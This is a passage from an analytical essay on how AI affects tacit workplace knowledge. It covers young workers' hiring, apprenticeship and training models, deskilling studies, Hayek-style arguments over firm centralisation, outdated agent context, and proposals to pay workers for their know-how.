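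Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring of young people also fell relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries. The drop came immediately, which casts a little doubt on AI as the cause, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a tool that was only weeks old.

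So firms seem to have turned away from beginners in particular, but this doesn't show that they wanted tacit knowledge. They may have found beginners harder to train remotely, or had plenty of experienced applicants. If AI had made experience much more valuable, experienced workers' pay should have risen faster in exposed jobs. Starting pay did rise slightly faster for older people hired into those jobs, but pay for people who stayed at the same firm rose more slowly in exposed jobs than in others. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

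Comparing experienced workers who are new to a firm with those who have been there for years would be more informative. An accountant with 20 years' experience who joined last month should be nearly as safe from automation as one who has spent those years at the firm if general skill protects people, but at much greater risk if local knowledge does.

### How solid is the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI, and their estimates depend a lot on the data and the method. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The American Community Survey is the Census Bureau's large annual household survey.

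| Data | Period | Difference in employment growth, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | November 2022 to June 2026 | −18 |
| ADP, allowing for education | November 2022 to June 2026 | −9 |
| ADP | 2022 to 2024 | −13 |
| American Community Survey | 2022 to 2024 | −2 (could be zero) |
| ADP, professional, information and financial services | 2022 to 2024 | −23 |
| American Community Survey, the same services | 2022 to 2024 | −21 |

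The education figure is hard to interpret. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

The national survey's results are close to ADP's for professional, information and financial services, which include much of the work this argument is about. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

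The timing also makes the decline harder to attribute to AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. A fading pandemic boom could account for 13 of those points. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, but the decline began more than two years before ChatGPT.

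The evidence from comparisons within the same firm has weakened. The study's first version, in August 2025, found that young people's employment had fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations after allowing for each firm's overall hiring. The same method applied to the new data gives a fall of about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance, although the estimate for the next most exposed group held up. ADP's clients are also larger than average, so some young people may have found similar jobs at small firms outside the sample.

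Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in summer 2026, when a new class of graduates was seeking work. Using the government's monthly household survey, they found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but it still hadn't risen significantly.

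This contradicts the payroll study less than it seems to, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a restaurant counts as employed, but not in an exposed occupation. Still, if AI had eliminated a large share of entry-level work without other jobs opening up, unemployment should have risen.

Remote work is a serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires mostly disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADP's data, the link with AI grew stronger and the one with remote work shrank. The methods were nearly the same, so the results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings instead of ADP's data.

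A gap among young workers in office jobs exposed to AI is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain and nobody knows how much of it AI caused.

### Learning from a worse teacher

If firms hire fewer beginners now, they may have fewer experienced people later. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor, told Axios (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026) that junior legal work has always both brought in fees and trained lawyers. An AI system that reviews contracts does the billable work without training a junior lawyer.

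Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, argues that automation can damage training even if every beginner still finds a job. His model works like this:

1. People spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices learn tacit knowledge by working with an expert, and end up exactly as skilled as that expert.
2. An expert's project involves *N* routine tasks. Machines do *I* of them and novices do the rest, so each active expert takes on *N* − *I* novices, which is more than one.
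3. There are as many novices as experts, so only the best experts get any. The next generation learns only from them, and average skill rises.
4. A new technology then automates Δ more tasks. The best experts need fewer novices, and the ones they no longer hire go to less skilled experts and learn from them instead.

Output grows each period by a factor of (*N* − *I*)<sup>θ</sup>, where θ increases with the gap between the best experts and the rest. The change reduces this factor to (*N* − *I* − Δ)<sup>θ</sup>.

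In Ide's numerical example, θ is 0.5, and each expert takes on 1.7 novices before the new technology arrives and 1.2 afterwards. The share of experts needed to train everyone rises from the best 59 per cent to the best 83 per cent, so more novices learn from mediocre teachers. Output jumps by 68 per cent, because the machines are twice as productive as novices at the tasks they take over and because more experts can work. But growth falls from 30 to 10 per cent a period, and after three periods output is slightly lower than it would have been without the technology.

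Those numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The 2025 version of the paper estimated that automating entry-level work could cut annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. Ide has since reworked the model heavily, so that range is at best a rough guide.

Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't repossess tacit knowledge if they default. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less useful. The expert therefore has no reason to consider the novice's lost future earnings when deciding whether to automate, and may do so even when society loses by it.

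The result reverses if AI lets the best experts run many more projects or creates new tasks for beginners, because those experts would then take on more beginners. Nobody has yet tracked whether AI is sending beginners to worse teachers. Ide cites press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. This is consistent with his account, but a weak job market could also explain it.

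Ide's main model also assumes that novices can get an expert's tacit knowledge only by working with that expert. This has some support from a study he cites by Emanuel and colleagues, in which young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. But the AI customer-support assistant passed on some of the best agents' know-how to people who had never met them. If AI can do this more widely, a beginner with a mediocre boss loses less than the model implies.

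### Paying for training with dull work

Firms are reluctant to pay for general training because a rival can hire the worker once trained. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms get round this by having juniors do useful work while they learn. For example, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews.

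Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens to this bargain when AI can do the dull work. AI raises the floor, because a junior is useful only once they can do something AI can't. It also raises the ceiling, because a fully trained person produces more with AI than before. The outcome depends on the ratio of the ceiling to the floor. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is always at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI.

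A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a junior earns nothing during training and could leave at any time to live on what they already know. They will stay only if the knowledge still to come is worth the wait, so the senior has to teach gradually. With an interest rate *r*, a junior who has *s* years left can be producing at most *e*<sup>−*rs*</sup> of what a fully trained person produces. If training lasts *T* years, everything the senior collects is worth

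*T* × *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>

at the start, measured in years of a trained person's output. This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. The junior then starts at 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, of full output.

If AI on its own produces less than 37 per cent of what a trained person does, it replaces only work below the junior's starting point, and nothing changes. If it produces more, the senior has to teach the junior more on the first day and has less left to trade for labour. With an interest rate of 10 per cent and a fixed ceiling, the bargain changes as follows:

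| Trained person's output relative to AI alone | Length of training | Value to the senior, in years of trained output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 1.25 | 2.2 years | 1.8 |

The senior loses little at a ratio of 2, but at 1.25 half the value is gone, and the senior may decide that a junior isn't worth the trouble. A higher ceiling would increase the value in every row, so a ratio below *e* puts training at risk but doesn't necessarily end it.

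Rayo suggests some remedies in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, or governments could offer grants and loans. He would prefer universities to teach general principles well enough that graduates start out more useful than AI alone.

Firms could also start beginners on harder work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that once AI does the codified tasks, only the hardest work still turns a junior into an expert, and that a firm has to accept some worse results while juniors learn on it. This might suit law better than invoice checking. The clerk can spot an odd invoice partly because she has seen thousands of ordinary ones. An assistant who saw only the cases the agent couldn't handle might never learn what a normal invoice looks like.

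### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A third group, whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers, did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

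Shen and Tamkin studied 52 mostly junior programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without, and were not significantly faster at the task. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code, though the first group may have been keener to learn.

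Experienced people may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, so changes in the patients or workload could also have contributed.

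*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models what could happen if heavy delegation to AI does slow learning. Workers who rely on AI become less skilled, and records of their work become less useful for training it, because they mostly repeat what it has already learned. Below a certain level of skill, rebuilding it takes too long to be worthwhile within a career. When everyone starts with little skill, workers hand 88 per cent of their work to AI, whereas a planner who took account of everyone's interests would choose 39 per cent. The planner's choice raises long-run welfare by about 12 per cent, but the gain shrinks to 0.3 per cent after counting the output lost while people relearn their skills. So even in this model, the case for making people use AI less is modest over any period current workers would care about.

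AI can also teach. The Turkish students whose version gave hints did no worse for using it, and the support agents kept much of their speed when their AI assistant broke down. The agents still had to judge each suggestion and deal with the customer's reply, whereas a programmer can paste in finished code without thinking about it at all.

None of these studies followed beginners for years or tested anything like the clerk's feeling about an odd invoice. Their results suggest a small precaution for the building firm, which could have an assistant make their own decisions on a sample of ordinary invoices before seeing the agent's answers, then discuss with the clerk any cases where the two differ. This would take some of the clerk's time, and the firm would have to do it while she still works there.

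## What changes in a firm once know-how can be copied?

If an agent can learn what the invoice clerk knows, the building firm can use that knowledge beyond her office. It could open ten branches and check all their invoices from one place, or a bigger competitor could buy the firm and do the same. Copying know-how may change who makes decisions and how big firms get, as well as who keeps a job.

### Hayek and the person on the spot

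The classic argument for leaving decisions to local people comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was arguing against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he accepted that a committee of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is spread across many people. A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about short-lived opportunities.

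Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a planning board in a usable form. The board would work from statistics, which lump together items whose differences matter for a particular decision. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about everywhere else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, mostly without knowing what caused the shortage.

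He was writing about whole economies, but a company faces a similar choice between its head office and its branches. His argument is weaker if software can collect what the shipper knows and pass it on.

### Who should own the café?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn Hayek's argument into a model and examine how AI affects it. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this effort. The three parties bargain over the proceeds afterwards. A manager who owns her café can still earn something if the bargaining fails, so she gains more from her effort.

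The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each of the three parties the average of what it adds when they arrive in random order. Half the time, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. One time in six, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and one time in three, she arrives last.

Let *v* be the extra value from a little more effort when she works with headquarters using only her own café. Let α be the share of *v* she could achieve alone, and *G* the extra value when all three parties work together, which is the same whoever owns the cafés. If the managers own them, her reward for the extra effort is

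*G*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2.

If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to run alone and the last term disappears. As long as local knowledge can't be transferred, she gets nothing in return, because headquarters can't use the second café without the manager who understands it. The managers therefore try less hard, and headquarters has no more reason to make an effort than before. Local ownership is better, as Hayek would have expected.

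Now suppose that AI can store what each manager knows. Headquarters can then run both cafés together even if one manager is missing, and this coordination multiplies the value of the other manager's effort by λ. Her reward becomes

*G*/3 + λ*v*/6,

which is larger than under local ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also gains more from its own effort when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership is better.

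With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. If *v* is £60 for an extra hour of effort, a manager who owns her café gets £10 + £6 = £16, on top of her third of *G*. Under central ownership she gets £10 × λ, which is £15 if λ is 1.5 and £20 if it is 2. Central ownership might still be better at 1.5, because headquarters' extra effort could be worth more than the effort the managers hold back. If a manager could achieve 80 per cent alone, the threshold would be 3.4.

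Headquarters also has to keep up with all the information it receives. In a larger version of the model with *N* managers, headquarters can handle only *K* of their cafés at a time, and central ownership is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, the threshold is about 4.8 if headquarters can handle 25 cafés and 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI lowers the threshold because it can read far more reports than a team of managers can.

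The model is about ownership, which is not quite the same as control over daily decisions. A chain can own every café and still let managers choose the menu. The model also assumes that knowledge either can't be transferred or transfers perfectly and for free, but most of what the invoice clerk knows fits neither description.

### Are firms centralising?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They cite the Mrs. Fields chain, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock.

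The four largest American retailers' share of sales has grown from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

This evidence fits the predictions, but nearly all of it predates language models, and concentration can rise for other reasons, such as mergers or cheaper transport. Mrs. Fields also centralised decisions without capturing tacit knowledge, because sales forecasts and fixed rules were enough for a cookie business. A better test would be whether branch managers lose authority after a company adopts AI, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest studying.

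Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe several forces that favour local decisions. AI may have trouble with rare cases that left few records, or with signals that only someone in the room can pick up. Even if AI made every decision, distance would still cause delays, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Law or public preference may also keep a human judge or pilot in charge. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though they acknowledge that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods.

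The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the opposite could happen. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers the local work. If AI can copy the knowledge at headquarters, a restaurant owner may no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He also notes that platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools for payments and logistics but let them make their own business decisions.

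Goldfarb's argument depends on wide access to AI, and so far access has spread quickly. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. He thinks decentralisation would also carry risks, since the same tools could help people carry out cyberattacks or spread misinformation.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards from headquarters, but expect the need for coordination to favour headquarters when the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of knowledge. A general model makes anyone fairly skilled at forecasting demand or writing advertisements, which helps the independent restaurant. Information about the habits of a firm's suppliers is in that firm's records, and head office can usually read a branch's records more easily than the branch can read head office's. AI could therefore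 make it easier to start a small firm while leaving branch managers in large firms with less to decide.

### When experts are scarce

Another reason for firms to exist is that experts have limited time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), less knowledgeable people do the routine work and bring the problems they can't solve to an expert. Each person has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve. Answering a question takes the expert a fraction *h* of the time needed for a whole job, whether or not she knows the answer. She can therefore support

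*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers with knowledge *z*.

Suppose the clerk can solve 95 per cent of invoice problems, while her assistants can solve 80 per cent and bring her the rest. If a question takes her half as long as a job, she can support ten assistants. Together they complete 9.5 jobs in the time one job takes, compared with 8.95 if all eleven worked separately, because she no longer spends time on easy invoices.

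Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge and are plentiful compared with people's time. The results depend on how much the agents know and whether they can do jobs alone or only give advice. The table shows wages calculated from the paper's equations for one of its examples, in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *h* is a half. A wage of 1 equals the value of one completed job.

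| AI in the economy | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Works alone, solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Works alone, solves 85% of problems | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Only advises, solves 85% of problems | 0.85 | 1.24 |

A weaker AI that works alone competes with people who do routine work. The best experts switch to supervising it, so the remaining human workers must ask less capable experts for help. A stronger AI that works alone also helps the least knowledgeable people, because they can get good answers cheaply. Someone who knows exactly as much as an AI that works alone is always worse off.

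If AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable people gain most. They get help at almost no cost, and AI does not compete for their jobs. Demand for top experts' advice falls. Total output is lower than when AI can also work alone, because some computing power goes unused. A rule that AI may only assist would therefore reduce both inequality and total output.

Ide and Talamàs use this difference to explain why the evidence seems to conflict. The customer-support assistant, which only gave advice, helped the weakest agents most. But after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for white-collar jobs that needed little knowledge fell and those for executives rose, which looks more like the effect of an AI that does routine work. The explanation is plausible, but job advertisements could have changed for many other reasons.

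The model rules out unemployment by assuming there is always more work than people and machines can do. In an extension where computing power is so plentiful that the work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The model's single scale of knowledge also fits the invoice clerk poorly, because a current AI system could help her with a question about accounting rules but need her help with one about the haulier.

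### Copied knowledge goes out of date

Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that businesses keep going by constantly making small adjustments to facts nobody knew the day before. On this view, copying what local people know today would not be enough.

*Context Engineering*, by cpwalker, a blogger who builds AI systems for lawyers, makes this the main objection to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. In his example, a start-up accepted risky contract terms in its early years to win customers. An AI system that learns from all the old contracts will treat those terms as the company's normal position. Someone who remembers why the company agreed to them has to tell the system which contracts to ignore. He believes this sort of work will remain necessary because firms will give better models harder tasks. He earns his living from such work, but the contract example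 is convincing.

Out-of-date knowledge can mislead an agent within a single session. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes an agent that read a shop's settings when free shipping started at orders of 100. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, but the agent said an order of 60 did not qualify because the old figure was still in its context window. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error from losing a fact, which can happen when an agent's owner changes the underlying model or moves its stored memory.

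The best evidence on written skills comes from software. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) looked at 105 new releases of 57 software projects, each with a set of agent skills written for the previous release. A typical release made 92 lines of the skills wrong. The skills still loaded normally, so the agent got no warning. The study included only releases that had made some guidance obsolete, so it doesn't show how often releases do this.

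They then gave six leading models the skills and the full list of changes to the software, and asked them to update the skills. Scores ranged from 29.9 to 69.7 per cent, on a measure that penalises both overlooking outdated lines and changing correct ones. Telling the models which files to look at improved the scores on the hardest cases, but many errors remained.

People don't seem to be doing much of this maintenance either. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, traced 3,709 skills that software projects had copied from a public collection and found that 53 per cent had never changed since. Many may not have needed to, since the format was still new. When people did maintain skills, they mostly added text and seldom removed any. This is more worrying, because an agent is likely to carry out an old instruction that a person might notice was wrong.

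Some errors are easy to catch. In the software project described in *Codified Context* (2026), outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes at least twice, and testing exposed both errors in the same session. The project also has a program that warns the agent when the code has changed but the document about it has not. Offices rarely have anything equivalent. If a haulier fixes its billing software, for example, it won't tell the building firm which of the firm's notes are now out of date.

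Nobody seems to have measured how fast ordinary office knowledge goes out of date. The closest figure comes from XCON, Digital's system for configuring computers, where about half of the rules changed each year. If a random tenth of the building firm's notes on its 400 suppliers became wrong each year, about 290 would still be right after three years, compared with only 50 if half became wrong each year. Computer parts in the 1980s probably changed faster than hauliers' habits, but the firm would have to check its notes to learn its own rate.

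A firm that removes the clerk who keeps its knowledge up to date needs another way to update it, and software can do part of this. An agent that compares loads and delivery dates will detect when the haulier stops billing twice, and it could ask suppliers to confirm their details once a year. But it won't learn from the accounts that the new operations director reads what he signs, or that the site foreman has stopped trusting a certain driver. People will have to tell it, and they may be less forthcoming with software than with a colleague of eleven years. The firm could keep one experienced person to handle doubtful invoices for several branches, since changes tend to show up first in those invoices. She would need enough contact with the sites to hear the gossip.

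### Should the law restrict copying?

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want the law to discourage what they call "expertise theft". The term covers AI companies using writers' and artists' work without payment, and employers using their own staff's performance to train systems that can replace them. They argue that few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to take their job. They call for laws that support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output, to give workers more control and preserve their incentive to learn. They don't claim that all AI training is theft, and they leave open how such ownership would work.

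A clerk still has her know-how after it is copied, so "theft" is a strong word for copying it. Ide and Talamàs note that knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. But copying makes the clerk's know-how less scarce, and she loses some of her pay as a result. That is a real loss, but a ban on copying would protect her by denying her know-how to everyone else. The weaker support agents would have had no help from the best agents' chats, and each branch of the building firm would have to discover the haulier's double billing at its own expense.

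It is also hard to say whose expertise it is. The clerk learned some of it from the foreman and her predecessor, and most of it while the firm was paying her. Ownership could become a barrier like the occupational licences that Acemoglu and colleagues criticise in the same paper for protecting established professionals from competition and raising prices. If each worker owned their records separately, the bargaining problem among workers with similar knowledge would remain.

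The incentive argument is stronger for knowledge that has to be kept up to date. The clerk would probably have learned about the haulier anyway, because catching its invoices was her job. She has much less reason to keep telling an agent what has changed if each correction makes her easier to replace.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a related danger for society as a whole. If AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts in response, the general knowledge that those efforts produce can eventually disappear. But in the model, pooling human knowledge more effectively always makes people better off and a collapse less likely. This is a reason to pay people for producing knowledge without letting them restrict others' access to it.

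A right to payment without a right to refuse would fit both points. The building firm could pay the clerk a yearly fee for each note she has checked and the agent still uses, and then share the notes with all its branches. It would also have to pay her for deleting notes, or she would have a reason to keep the haulier's entry after the double billing had stopped.
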